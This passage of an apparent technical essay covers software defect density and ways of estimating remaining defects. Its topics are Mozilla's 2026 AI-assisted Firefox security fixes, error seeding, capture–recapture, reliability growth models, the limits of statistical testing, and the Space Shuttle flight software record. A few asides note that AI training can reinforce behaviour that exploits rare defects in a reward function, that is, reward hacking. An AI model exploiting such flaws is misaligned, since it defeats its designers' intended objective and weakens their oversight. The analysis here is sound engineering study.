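Mozilla's own use of language models thus accounted for about 345 of the 423 security bugs fixed that month, or 82%. The monthly total had been between 20 and 30 in 2025 and between 60 and 70 in February and March 2026. Security.NL's *Mozilla dichtte mede dankzij AI vorige maand ruim vierhonderd Firefox-lekken* gives 258 for all of 2025, so Mozilla fixed more security bugs in one month than in the whole previous year. The rise came from changes in search effort and method, so Derek Jones's objection to defect counts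 applies especially strongly here.

A count of published advisory entries would miss most of these bugs. The Firefox 150 advisory has only 41 entries, because Mozilla grouped the bugs its own staff had found into three entries that cover 316 bugs, some of them found by other means. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* inferred that many of the 271 were probably minor because only three entries credited Claude, but Mozilla later rated two-thirds of them high severity. The three credited entries were for bugs that Anthropic had reported months earlier.

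### The density that the new bugs add

The Next Web gives the size of Firefox only as "millions of lines", so the density depends on an assumption:

| Assumed size | 271 bugs, per KLOC | All 423 April fixes, per KLOC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million lines | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 5 million lines | 0.054 | 0.085 |
| 10 million lines | 0.027 | 0.042 |
| 20 million lines | 0.014 | 0.021 |

Even at the smallest of these sizes, the 271 bugs add only 0.14 per KLOC. That is well below the average of 0.38 for the largest programs in Shah's survey, but the survey covers defects of every kind, while the Firefox figure covers only security bugs that one method found in one period. The earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 found about four other bugs for each security flaw. At that ratio, 271 security flaws would imply about 1,100 further bugs and a combined density of 0.69 per KLOC for a program of 2 million lines,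 or 0.28 for one of 5 million. Nobody has tested whether the ratio holds for the later search, which had different instructions.

Dividing by the size of the whole program also understates the defect density in the code that was searched, because Mozilla directed the system at particular files and functions, chosen using human judgement and automated signals. The Opus search produced 112 reports from nearly 6,000 files, which gives a rough density of about 19 per thousand files without needing a line count.

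### Whether the defects can all be found

Mozilla argued in *The zero-days are numbered*, its announcement of the 271 bugs, that the defects in software like Firefox are finite and that developers will soon be able to find them all. Its first reason was that Firefox's designers divided it into modules so that people could reason about whether each is correct, which limits how complicated its defects can be. Its second was that Mozilla had found no category of vulnerability that expert researchers could discover and Claude Mythos Preview could not. If machines can cheaply find whatever the best people can find, the undiscovered defects should eventually run out.

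Mozilla wrote in May that latent bugs remained. The monthly number of fixes later fell from its April peak, though the size of the decline is uncertain. Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, cites a late-October statement by Mozilla that it had issued more than seven times as many security fixes since February as in the same period of 2025. If the 258 fixes of 2025 were spread evenly over the year, the 2026 total for those nine months is at least 1,350. February, March and April account for about 550 of them, which leaves about 130 a month from May to October. On this estimate, the rate fell by about two-thirds after April but stayed around six times as high as in 2025.

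Counts for single releases suggest a smaller decline. Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 vulnerabilities, 108 of them high-severity, according to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi*. That count is not directly comparable with the 41 entries for Firefox 150, because Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory-safety bug that its staff find, as Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*. They add that vendors need not assign CVEs to such bugs, so the number of CVEs is not a reliable measure of security.

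Counting bugs instead of entries gives a fairer comparison. If each of the 38 ordinary entries for Firefox 150 describes one bug, that release fixed about 354. It probably collected about four weeks of fixes, because Mozilla has halved its release cycle since then and Firefox 159 came two weeks after its predecessor. The rate therefore barely fell, from about 88 bugs a week in April to 84 in October. One release may be unusual, though. A month earlier, updates to Chrome and Firefox together fixed just over 100 vulnerabilities (Arghire, 2026, *Chrome, Firefox Updates Patch Over 100 Vulnerabilities*). By late October the combined figure was 219, including 52 in Chrome (Arghire, 2026, *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*).

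Other searchers also kept finding bugs after Mozilla's first large search. Of the 167 in Firefox 159, Mozilla's staff reported 102, the AI company OpenAI 41 and independent researchers 24. OpenAI says its newer model GPT-6 Cyber has identified 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). Some of these bugs may be in code written after April, and published totals do not separate those from bugs in older code. The totals therefore cannot refute Mozilla's claim, but they give it little support so far.

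Anthropic found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open source projects while testing Claude Opus 4.6, and Google fixed a record 429 vulnerabilities in Chrome in June. Well-tested programs therefore had large backlogs of flaws, but we can't tell from these counts how many remain, because they come from different programs and from searches of unknown thoroughness.

A proper test would repeatedly search one fixed version of Firefox, first with one model until it found almost no new defects, and then with a stronger one. If the stronger model also found almost nothing, that would be good evidence for the claim. Nobody has published such an experiment for Firefox. A falling yield from a single model would not be enough, because each method exhausts the defects it can detect while others remain in the program. For example, language models found serious bugs in some of the code that Mozilla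 and outside researchers had already fuzzed extensively. Mozilla's comparison with expert researchers has the same limit, since it does not cover defects that neither people nor current models can find.

Mozilla's results include better evidence for a narrower claim, that developers can prevent whole categories of defect. In earlier years, researchers had repeatedly used the same general method to get past one of Firefox's protective barriers, so Mozilla changed the design instead of repairing each case separately. In the 2026 logs, the AI system tried that method many times, and the new design blocked every attempt. Changing the design in this way can lower the defect rate without finding every bug, and it is closer to the approach of teams that build correctness into a program from the start.

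Even if all the defects could be found, people would still have to repair them. Mozilla received its models free of charge, although the list price of Claude Mythos Preview was $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output, according to 何 (2026), in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*. The repairs were a larger burden, with more than 100 people contributing code. By November the Firefox team was spending 27% of its engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier. If 7% of repairs introduce a new defect, as Capers Jones assumes, the 423 fixes in April would also have added about 30 defects.

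## Statistical estimates of the defects that remain

Each new search of Firefox found defects that earlier searches had missed, but the counts did not show how many were left. Three statistical methods estimate that number, using either the share of planted errors that testers find, the overlap between the defects that different reviewers find, or the rate at which new failures appear during testing. All three tend to give estimates that are too low, because some defects are much harder to find than others and the hard ones rarely show up in the data.

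### Error seeding

Harlan Mills of IBM described error seeding in an unpublished manuscript from 1970. Someone plants S artificial defects in a program and hides their locations from the testers. If the testers then find s of the planted defects and n real ones, the estimated number of real defects is

N = n × S / s

Say a manager plants 20 defects, and the testers find 16 of them along with 40 real ones. They found 80% of the planted defects. Assuming they also found 80% of the real ones, there were 50 real defects, of which 10 remain.

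The estimate is imprecise when few defects are planted. If testers find 16 of 20 planted defects, a 95% confidence interval for their success rate runs from about 58% to 92%. If they also find 40 original defects, the program could have started with about 43 to 69, so between 3 and 29 would remain.

A larger error comes from assuming that planted defects are as hard to find as real ones. The easiest defects to plant are simple slips, which are also easy to find. If the testers found 80% of the planted defects but only 40% of the program's 100 real ones, the method would estimate that 10 real defects remain, when 60 do. Anyone can plant a wrong sign in the cleaning robot's reward function, but planting a specification error like the one about emptying the bin requires thinking of a mistake that the designers would not notice. Seeding therefore measures how well testers find the kinds of defect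 that someone has already thought of.

### Capture–recapture

Capture–recapture needs no planted defects. Biologists use it to estimate animal populations, and Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, date its introduction to software inspections to 1992. Suppose one reviewer finds 30 defects, another finds 24, and 18 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 18 of the first reviewer's 30, or 60%. If she found the same share of all the defects, her 24 are 60% of the total:

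N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

The reviewers found 36 different defects, so an estimated 4 remain. The standard error for this kind of estimate gives a 95% interval for the total that reaches about 45, so anywhere from 0 to 9 defects could remain. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, note that most research had published only single estimates, and recommend intervals because they are more informative.

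The interval is valid only if the reviewers work independently and every defect is equally easy to find. For example, a program might contain 30 easy defects, each with a 90% chance of being found by a given reviewer, and 30 hard ones, each with a 10% chance. On average, each reviewer finds 30 defects, about 25 of which the other also finds. The formula gives a total of about 37, so only about 1 defect seems to remain. In fact about 25 remain, nearly all of them hard. The estimate is too low because both reviewers found mostly the same easy defects, and the formula gives a lower total when their findings overlap more.

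Searchers who look for different things cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. In the previous section's hypothetical program of 100,000 lines, users had reported 50 defects and a new static analyser found 30, with 5 in common. The formula gives 50 × 30 / 5 = 300 defects, or 3.0 per KLOC, compared with the 0.75 then known. But static analysers and users tend to notice different kinds of defect, which keeps the overlap small, so 300 may be far too high.

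More elaborate models allow for some defects being harder to find than others. Ahrefors and colleagues report that most evaluations recommend one called Mh-JK, which uses a statistical technique called the jackknife. Its simplest form takes the number of different defects found by k reviewers and adds (k − 1)/k times the number that only one reviewer found. If five reviewers find 40 different defects, and 10 of those were each found by only one reviewer, the estimate is 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 48. The correction is only partial. For the program with 30 easy and 30 hard defects, two reviewers would get an estimate of about 41 instead of 60.

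Experiments have found the same bias. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* compared several models on data from actual inspections. With fewer than four inspectors, no model was accurate enough, and the underestimates were substantial. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also attribute underestimates to assumptions that software development does not fully meet. Filtering the data and applying a factor based on experience improved the estimates in their experiment. In *An Experimental Evaluation of an Experience-Based Capture-Recapture Method in Software Code Inspections*, Runeson and Wohlin (1998) then tested an experience-based method on C code inspections and again got significantly better results.

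Such a factor requires similar earlier documents whose true number of defects is known. Few teams that write reward functions or behaviour specifications have that record, and few assign four independent reviewers. Even for ordinary software, Ahrefors and colleagues concluded that the field had many evaluations of the method but needed more experience of using it in practice.

### Reliability growth models

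Reliability growth models use the times at which a program fails during testing. If programmers repair each defect as it appears, failures should become rarer, and the rate of decline gives an estimate of how many defects are left. Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*, published one of the simplest versions. Their model treats failures as random events whose average rate is proportional to the number of defects remaining:

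dm/dt = b(a − m), which gives m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

Here m(t) is the expected number of defects found by time t, a is the expected number at the start, and b is the rate at which each defect causes a failure. The expected number remaining is a·e^(−bt).

Suppose testers find 60 defects in the first 100 hours and 24 in the next 100. The second count is 40% of the first, so e^(−100b) = 0.4 and the detection rate b is about 0.0092 per hour. The first 100 hours therefore reveal 60% of all the defects, and the estimated total a is 60/0.6 = 100. After 200 hours the testers have found 84, so an estimated 16 remain. The testers can check the model against its prediction that they will find about 10 of these in the following 100 hours.

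The model assumes that every defect causes failures at the same rate. If the program also had 50 defects that each caused a failure once in 100,000 hours, together they would cause only 0.1 failures on average in the first 200 hours, so the testers would probably see none of them. The model would still fit the data well and estimate 16 remaining defects when there were 66.

It also assumes that every repair works. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that most growth models either assume this or average out the setbacks from bad repairs. They consider that unacceptable for safety-critical software, because there is no limit to how much damage a bad repair can do. In their view, the only way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the program for a long time afterwards without a failure.

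### A stopping rule for Space Shuttle software

Schneidewind (1997), in *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software*, used a related model to help decide when the Space Shuttle's flight software had received enough testing. His formula for the expected number of remaining failures is

r(t) = (α/β) × e^(−β(t − s + 1))

Schneidewind's curve has the same shape as Goel and Okumoto's, with α/β in place of a, and β in place of b. Unlike them, he fits the curve only to failures from a starting interval s onwards, because the program and the way people develop it both change, and old failures may no longer represent either. He chooses the s that gives the smallest prediction errors on past data.

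His rule has two conditions. The expected number of remaining failures must be below 1, and the predicted time to the next failure must exceed the length of the mission. One release had failed seven times in 18 intervals, each 30 days of continuous running. With α = 0.534, β = 0.061 and s = 9, the model predicted 4.76 more failures, with the next about 116 days away. A typical mission for this release lasted eight days, so it easily met the second condition but not the first. Testing until interval 52, almost three more years of continuous running, would reduce the expected number of remaining failures to 0.60.

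An expected number of remaining failures below 1 can still leave a substantial chance of at least one. If the remaining failures follow a Poisson distribution, as they do in Goel and Okumoto's model, that chance is 45% at an average of 0.60 and 63% at an average of 1. Schneidewind presents the rule as one tool alongside inspections, reviews, change control and experienced judgement.

He could compare some predictions with later events. For three other releases, the model predicted 0.95, 1.87 and 7.36 remaining failures, and the actual numbers were 1, 2 and 4. He reports a mean relative error of 23% over 18 predictions of various kinds. That is good for such rare events, but the mix of predictions makes the model look more accurate than it is. He counts two predictions of the time to the next failure twice, under different headings, and includes four predictions of the total number of failures,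 even though many of those failures had already happened. For one release, the model predicted a total of 12.87 and the actual total was 13, but 11 of those had occurred before the prediction. None of the 47 failures in the four releases was in the most severe category, so the comparison is weak evidence about failures that could kill a crew.

### Why removing defects may barely change reliability

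The number of remaining defects is a poor guide to how often a program will fail. The best-known evidence is Ed Adams's 1984 IBM study, in which about a third of the defects would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation, and fewer than 2% caused the frequent failures.

A hypothetical program with 1,000 defects in similar proportions shows the effect. Only the 5,000 years in this table come from Adams, and the other two times are assumptions:

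| Kind of defect | Number | Time between failures, per defect | Failures a year from the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 20 | 5 years | 4.00 |
| Intermediate | 640 | 500 years | 1.28 |
| Rare | 340 | 5,000 years | 0.07 |

Removing all 340 rare defects would lower the defect density by 34% and the number of failures by about 1%, while removing the 20 frequent ones would lower density by 2% and failures by 75%.

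Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive repair comes from fixing a small number of defects with high failure rates, which users find early in a program's life. Once code has had hundreds of months of use, he argued, a typical customer does better to repair most defects only when they cause trouble, since each repair can introduce new errors. Littlewood and Strigini, citing his work, add that the reliability of some large systems eventually levels off because a repair becomes as likely to do harm as good.

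In *Software reliability*, Nagel and Skrivan describe a controlled experiment with similar results. They ran programs repeatedly on independently generated random inputs to estimate the failure rate of each error separately. The rates varied so widely that Nagel and Skrivan considered many popular reliability models invalid. For one program, the probability of failure per input was 0.98 after the first repair. The second and third repairs reduced it to 0.0026, a factor of almost 400, and the next three reduced it to 0.00077, a factor of about three.

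Adams's rates describe ordinary customers, to whom a 5,000-year defect is harmless because they are not looking for it. An attacker may search for it deliberately. Training an AI system can have a similar effect on the defects in a reward function, because it reinforces any behaviour that happens to earn more reward. A condition that random use would almost never produce can then become common. Adams's rates may therefore be much too low for a program that is under attack or used as a reward function.

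### How much testing can show

Testers can limit the failure rate without knowing anything about individual defects. If a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). Rates that would make such a run less likely than 5% are implausible, and solving e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure could still fail as often as once in 333 hours. Showing that it fails less than once in a billion hours would take about three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one computer and 34 years on 10,000 computers running at once.

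One failure in a billion hours is a common target for aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini quote it from US guidance on catastrophic failures in civil airliners, though the guidance excluded software faults. They explain that the target isn't absurdly strict, since at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Those figures imply about 100 million flying hours, so even if the whole fleet flew for 30 years without a failure, it would supply only about a thirtieth of the evidence needed to show that the target had been met.

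Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their example uses a stricter requirement of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, which means an average of ten billion hours between failures. Testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years on average to see a failure.

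Reliability growth models also lead to impractical test times. Butler and Finelli extended the trends from Nagel and Skrivan's six programs until the predicted failure rate met the requirement. Even if the trends continued perfectly, finding the last defect that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini show diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total test time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

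Tests can run faster than real time, which helps most with systems that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day could meet their requirement after about 1.3 years of testing at ten inputs a second. A flight-control system already receives about ten inputs a second in normal use, so testing it at that rate would save little time. For nuclear plants, Littlewood and Strigini cite draft British guidance that nobody should assume safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the 3/n rule, showing a failure rate that low takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, and a simulator may well be able to provide that many.

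Running tests faster also doesn't show whether each result was correct. Butler and Finelli note that checking the answer often takes longer than running the program. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but say that doubts about the test equipment and the method of judging answers then limit confidence. This is a serious difficulty for hand-written AI objectives, because the bound of 3/n holds only if the checker can recognise a wrong reward, and a checker that shares the designers' mistake will miss the wrong rewards it causes.

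### Several versions of one program

Engineers have hoped to reach very low failure rates by having separate teams write several versions of a program and using the majority output. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a trillion.

Knight and Leveson tested whether versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions and a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are difficult for everyone, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Capture–recapture has the same problem when two reviewers miss the same hard defects.

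Testing can't establish that versions of a program fail independently at very low failure rates either. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours, but in the example they do so once in ten million. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the engineers would conclude that the system was about a thousand times more reliable than it is.

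### Prior evidence, proof and conservative estimates

The main reply to these limits is that testing is never the only evidence. Littlewood and Strigini treat this reply with Bayesian statistics, which combine a prior belief with new data. For an observer who starts with no information about the failure rate, the probability that a program survives another t hours after t₀ failure-free hours is

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

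Given only a weak prior belief about its reliability, software that has run for some time without failing has a 50% chance of surviving as long again. A stronger prior belief improves the result, but almost all the confidence must then come from that belief instead of the testing. For example, an observer who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants a median time to failure of a million hours must essentially believe in the million hours before testing starts.

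A developer's record can be used to estimate the chance that the next program will succeed. If a method has produced n successful programs and no failures, and the observer starts with no other information, that probability is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, which is encouraging for an ordinary product but leaves one chance in twelve that the program misses its target. The calculation also assumes that the new program is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure that similarity.

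Mathematical proof could justify a much stronger belief because it covers every input instead of a sample. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that engineers must design systems with proof in mind, because formal methods are practical only for suitable designs. Littlewood and Strigini accept that better tools can reduce errors in proofs. Their more basic objection is that a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

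The aviation guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote relies on good practice instead of a numerical requirement for software errors, on the grounds that no available method gives sufficiently trustworthy numbers. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 does recommend statistical testing, but recognises that it can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability.

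Some engineers cite the limits as a reason to leave probabilities out of software certification. Littlewood and Strigini rejected that conclusion in their 2011 article, because people who disagree about which practices are safer need a way to compare the uncertainty. They also denied having set a universal limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The reliability that testers can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available.

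Their article gives more weight to the probability of perfection, the chance that a program has no defect that could cause the failures in question. Good practice and proof are evidence of this, they argue, and not of any particular failure rate. Suppose an assessor gives a program a prior probability θ of being perfect and knows nothing about its failure rate if it isn't. Let x be the chance that an imperfect version would run for t hours without failing. After t failure-free hours, the chance of a failure in the next t hours is

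(1 − θ)x(1 − x) / (θ + (1 − θ)x)

A conservative assessor chooses the value of x that makes the chance of failure as large as possible. With θ = 0.9, that chance is at most 2.6%, compared with 50% for the observer who started with no information. With θ = 0.5, it is at most 17%. Statisticians call this approach conservative Bayesian inference.

The approach is most useful for programs with long service lives. If a program has a 90% chance of being perfect, the chance that it ever fails is at most 10%, however long it runs. A failure rate of one in a billion hours gives the fleet of 1,000 aircraft about the same lifetime risk. The two claims differ in other ways, since an imperfect program might fail in the first month and then repeatedly, in every aircraft that carries it.

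The result also depends heavily on the 90%. Justifying that figure with the formula for a developer's record would require eight earlier programs, all of them perfect, and no amount of failure-free use can confirm that they were. Records of how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false would help, but Littlewood and Strigini reported in 2011 that nobody was collecting them.

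## The Space Shuttle flight software record

NASA's Space Shuttle flight software is the best-known example of a large program with very few defects. Published counts range from one defect in a 420,000-line version to more than 300 in an earlier version that was probably a little shorter. These counts are compatible because they cover different periods. The first includes only defects that engineers knew about in 1996, and probably only those new in that version. The second includes every defect they found in the 1986 software over the next 25 years.

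### The software and its releases

The Primary Avionics Software System (PASS) controlled the Shuttle in flight. It handled the commands that throttled the engines, fired the steering jets and guided the landing, whether the crew or the autopilot was flying, according to a case study in the National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996). IBM wrote PASS for NASA in HAL/S, a language designed for the Shuttle. The vehicle was unstable during ascent and descent, so it needed constant control. SLDinfo's *Two Aerospace Eras Cross* quotes engineer Andrew Klausman as saying that 120 milliseconds without control could be enough to lose the vehicle.

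Four of the five onboard computers ran identical copies of PASS. They compared their inputs and outputs every 3 to 4 milliseconds and could drop a failed computer. This protected against broken hardware but not against defects in the program, which all four copies shared. The fifth computer therefore ran a separate backup system of about 90,000 lines, written by a different contractor. No crew had needed it in flight by the time of the 1996 case study.

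PASS had about 400,000 lines of code according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), and about 420,000 according to the later case study. The computers had too little memory for all of it, so they loaded only the part needed for each phase of a flight. A separate 1.4 million lines of ground software built, tested and configured PASS. A defect in the ground software could hide defects in the flight software or introduce new ones.

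NASA released a new version about once a year to add functions, repair defects and adapt to new hardware. Each version took up to 28 months, so the teams worked on several at once. The 1993 assessment lists 14 releases between 1983 and 1991, each of which changed between 1,100 and 32,000 lines, with an average of about 10,800. *Defect evolution in a product line environment* (Zelkowitz and Rus, 2004) gives larger figures for nine releases completed after 1988. Each of these changed between 21,900 and 57,200 lines, and the average was 44,840, or about 10% of the system. On either set of figures, most of the code in any version came from earlier ones.

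### From requirement to flight

NASA kept direct control of the software and its requirements instead of leaving them to the company that built the vehicle. Nancy Leveson, a software-safety researcher who chaired the 1993 committee, describes the process in Communications of the ACM. Before anyone wrote code, NASA and its contractors agreed in detail on what the software had to do, how and under what conditions. They still made more than 2,000 changes to the requirements between 1975 and the first flight in 1981, and more throughout the programme. A NASA board ranked proposed changes by their benefits, including safety, performance and cost. For each approved change, a database recorded the requirements, code modules and releases it affected. Programmers had to change the specification whenever they changed the code.

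Developers and verifiers looked for errors from the requirements stage onwards and reviewed the code together in moderated meetings. Programming a release usually took about eight months. The developer's verification group, which was separate from the programmers, then tested the release for about another eight months before delivery. NASA then spent six to nine months running the software on flight hardware and training crews with it before a mission.

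In 1988, after the loss of the Shuttle Challenger, NASA added a second check by an outside company, Intermetrics. Its staff mostly analysed the developer's code and tests instead of running their own. They covered 15 functions at first and only six from 1992, for lack of money, and concentrated on software for ascent and descent. Zelkowitz and Rus, in *The Role of Independent Verification and Validation*, analysed 773 issues that this company recorded between 1988 and mid-1999:

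| Severity | Meaning | Issues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Could cause loss of control, an explosion or another hazard | 18 |
| 2 | Could prevent the mission from achieving its objectives | 4 |
| 3 | Visible to the crew but no threat to safety or the mission | 134 |
| 4 | Minor departure from requirements, including paperwork | 380 |
| 5 | Programming standards and maintenance | 237 |

The crew would never have noticed about 80% of these issues, about a third concerned documentation, and some were not defects. Only one issue of the highest severity flew on a Shuttle after the outside checks began, and it was in dormant code. Zelkowitz and Rus also report that serious defects became much rarer than in the 1980s. They take this as evidence that the checks were valuable, but the developer's process and test facilities improved over the same years, so the effect of the checks can't be separated from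 the effect of those improvements.

The engineers knowingly left many minor defects in place because any edit could introduce a new one, so the project never aimed for a low count of unresolved defects. Engineers usually waited to fix a defect until its module needed changing for another reason, and some proposed changes waited more than nine years. Ed Adams had reached the same conclusion from IBM's data on faulty repairs.

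### The defect database

The project recorded every fault that anyone found, including those that inspections found before the software was built. A record gave the lines of code involved, the conditions for a failure, its probability and severity, how long the fault had existed and why nobody had noticed it earlier. After each discovery, the team followed four steps:

1. Remove the fault.
2. Identify its root cause.
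3. Correct the weakness in the process that let it escape earlier detection.
4. Search the rest of the software for similar faults.

The fourth step uses one defect to find others, which ordinary testing does not do. It was also meant to improve later inspections, because it added checks for that kind of mistake to the standard procedure.

Engineers can also use the dates in the database to count the defects that were in the software on a past date but unknown at the time. If they find a fault in 1995 and trace it to code from 1980, for example, they can add it to the defect count for every version between those years. Few of the programs in the industry surveys had records good enough for this.

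### The figures from 1996

The famous figures come from *They Write the Right Stuff* (Fishman, 1996), an article in the magazine *Fast Company*. It reports that the last three versions of the program had one error each, that the last 11 had 17 in total, and that commercial programs of equivalent complexity would have 5,000. The article calls the software "bug-free" immediately before giving these counts.

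The comparison with commercial software is probably too generous to the Shuttle. Its commercial figure of 5,000 errors in 420,000 lines is about 12 per KLOC. In the survey by Shah and colleagues, programs between 400,000 and 2 million lines averaged 3.3 per KLOC, which would give about 1,400 errors. The Shuttle's numbers would still be far better if both counts covered the same kinds of error.

They almost certainly did not. Each version contained most of the code of the one before it, including defects that engineers found only years later. A count of one can only mean known defects, and most likely those that arose in the work on that version. The number of changed lines is then the better divisor:

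| Count | Per thousand total lines | Per thousand changed lines |
|---|---|---|
| One error in a version | 0.0024 | 0.022 |
| 17 errors in 11 versions | 0.0037 | 0.034 |

The second column divides by 420,000 lines, and the third divides by 44,840, the average number of changed lines from Zelkowitz and Rus, which makes the density about nine times higher. Some of the 11 versions may date from the 1980s, when releases were smaller. With the 1993 assessment's average of 10,800 changed lines, 17 errors in 11 versions would be 0.14 per KLOC.

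If the last three versions had one error each, the previous eight had 14 between them, or 1.75 each. These figures alone can't show whether the process was improving or whether engineers found more errors in the older versions because they had used them for longer.

### Defects that engineers found later

James Orr, who tested the Shuttle's flight software before the first mission, published an analysis of its most dangerous defects in 2015, four years after the last mission. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) reports that the project recorded 2,764 errors in PASS before the first flight in April 1981. They came from 16 major releases to test laboratories, crew simulators and the launch site. For a program of 400,000 lines, this is about 7 errors per KLOC, but the program was probably smaller then. If every line changed in the releases of 1983 to 1991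 had been an addition, the program would have had about 248,000 lines in 1981, and the density would be about 11 errors per KLOC.

Lack of computer time was one obstacle to finding more defects. Before the first flight, the project could run either three tests at once, each on one flight computer, or one test that used three computers. One of Orr's tests took 18 hours, but he had only three hours of computer time each weekend, so a run took six or seven weeks. The project could run at least six tests at once only after moving the fleet to faster computers in 1991.

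When Challenger was lost in January 1986, PASS still contained more than 300 errors that engineers would discover over the following 25 years. The accident had nothing to do with software. No published count of the program's size in 1986 is available, but it can be estimated from the releases between 1987 and 1991, which changed 88,300 lines. The program had about 312,000 lines in 1986 if all of these added to its length, and about 400,000 if none did. The error density was therefore between 0.75 and 0.96 per KLOC, or slightly more because the count was over 300.

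This is about 200 to 400 times the density that the 1996 article implies for a whole version. It is still low, since Shah's average for programs of similar size is about four times higher, and few of those programs can have had 25 more years of such close scrutiny. The Shuttle's count also includes defects of every severity. A 1986 analysis found that only about one in 50 of the errors recorded in the ascent and entry software since the first flight could have caused the loss of the crew and vehicle. At that rate, about six of 300 errors would be that serious. Engineers found five such errors between the Challenger accident and the next flight in September 1988.

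Orr's records for 1988 list 290 latent errors and 16 failures. He estimated that about 6% of the existing errors appeared as failures each year. Six per cent of 290 is 17.4, which is close to 16, though he probably used the 1988 data to make the estimate. The Shuttle flew only twice that year, so most of the failures probably happened in simulators and test laboratories.

If 6% of the remaining defects are found each year, half of a group would remain after about 11 years. Some errors from before 1981 lasted much longer, and engineers were still finding them in 2009. If 290 errors remained in 1988, the same rate would leave about 177 in 1996, the year of the famous article. Inspections would have removed more and new releases would have added some, so the true number could be well above or below this, though it was probably far more than one.

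The count for 1986 also omits any defects that no one ever found. If defects had been found only through failures, at a rate of 6% of those remaining each year, 25 years would have revealed about 79% of them. The original total would then have been about 380, with about 80 never found. Audits and code reviews revealed others, so 80 is probably too high, but there is no reason to think that every defect was found.

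### The computer lock-up of 1981

Orr lists seven potential loss-of-crew defects in software that NASA had flown or was about to fly. The first appeared on 30 September 1981 in a simulator in Houston, where the crew of the second mission had returned for more practice after a fuel spill on the launch pad delayed their flight. They were rehearsing an emergency landing at Rota, Spain, after the failure of all three main engines.

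The defect was in a module that connected the propellant tanks of the larger manoeuvring engines to the small steering jets. The module needed several passes to finish its work, and a stored case number told it which part to run next. The lock-up developed as follows:

1. The module began its sequence after the second engine failed.
2. The third engine failed about a second later, which interrupted the module and started it again.
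3. The restart did not reset the case number, so the number was invalid.
4. The module did not check the number, and the computer jumped to unrelated code.
5. That code eventually altered the program status word, which holds the next instruction and the settings for interrupts. It set a signal for arithmetic overflow and switched on an interrupt that was normally off.
6. The operating system detected the interrupt, logged it, restored the old status word and immediately detected the same interrupt again.

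The computers did nothing but repeat the last step every 345 microseconds. All four ran the same program, so all four locked up, and a large X appeared on the crew's displays. The crew switched to the backup system after 10 seconds, and it worked.

The first Shuttle mission had flown with this defect five months earlier. The defect could take effect only if the third engine failed between 0.91 and 1.42 seconds after the second. Orr puts the probability at less than 1 in 240, a limit based on the estimated risk of a catastrophic engine failure, so the true probability may have been far lower.

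For the fourth step of its procedure, the team searched for other modules that took several passes. For each one, engineers asked what would happen if the activity restarted early, stopped halfway, took too long or received a value that changed while it was running. They later added these questions to their regular inspections.

The search missed a very similar defect in the same propellant function. If a second engine failed within 1.5 seconds of the start of the process, a key value could change halfway through, and the steering jets would fire without propellant. The backup system could not have recovered from this. A reviewer had apparently examined the value in 1981 and explained the problem away, because the requirements for the two kinds of emergency were confusing. The defect was present on nearly all flights up to Challenger's last. IBM's engineers found it in March 1986, while reviewing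 a change for a later computer.

### The timing error of 1984

The second defect involved the commands that separated the solid rocket boosters and the external fuel tank from the Shuttle. PASS sent an "arm" command and then a "fire" command to an electronic device, the master events controller. PASS ran its most urgent tasks 25 times a second. After programmers added functions over several releases, two modules could run in the same cycle, which added a delay between the two commands. Orr estimates that this would have happened on one launch in six.

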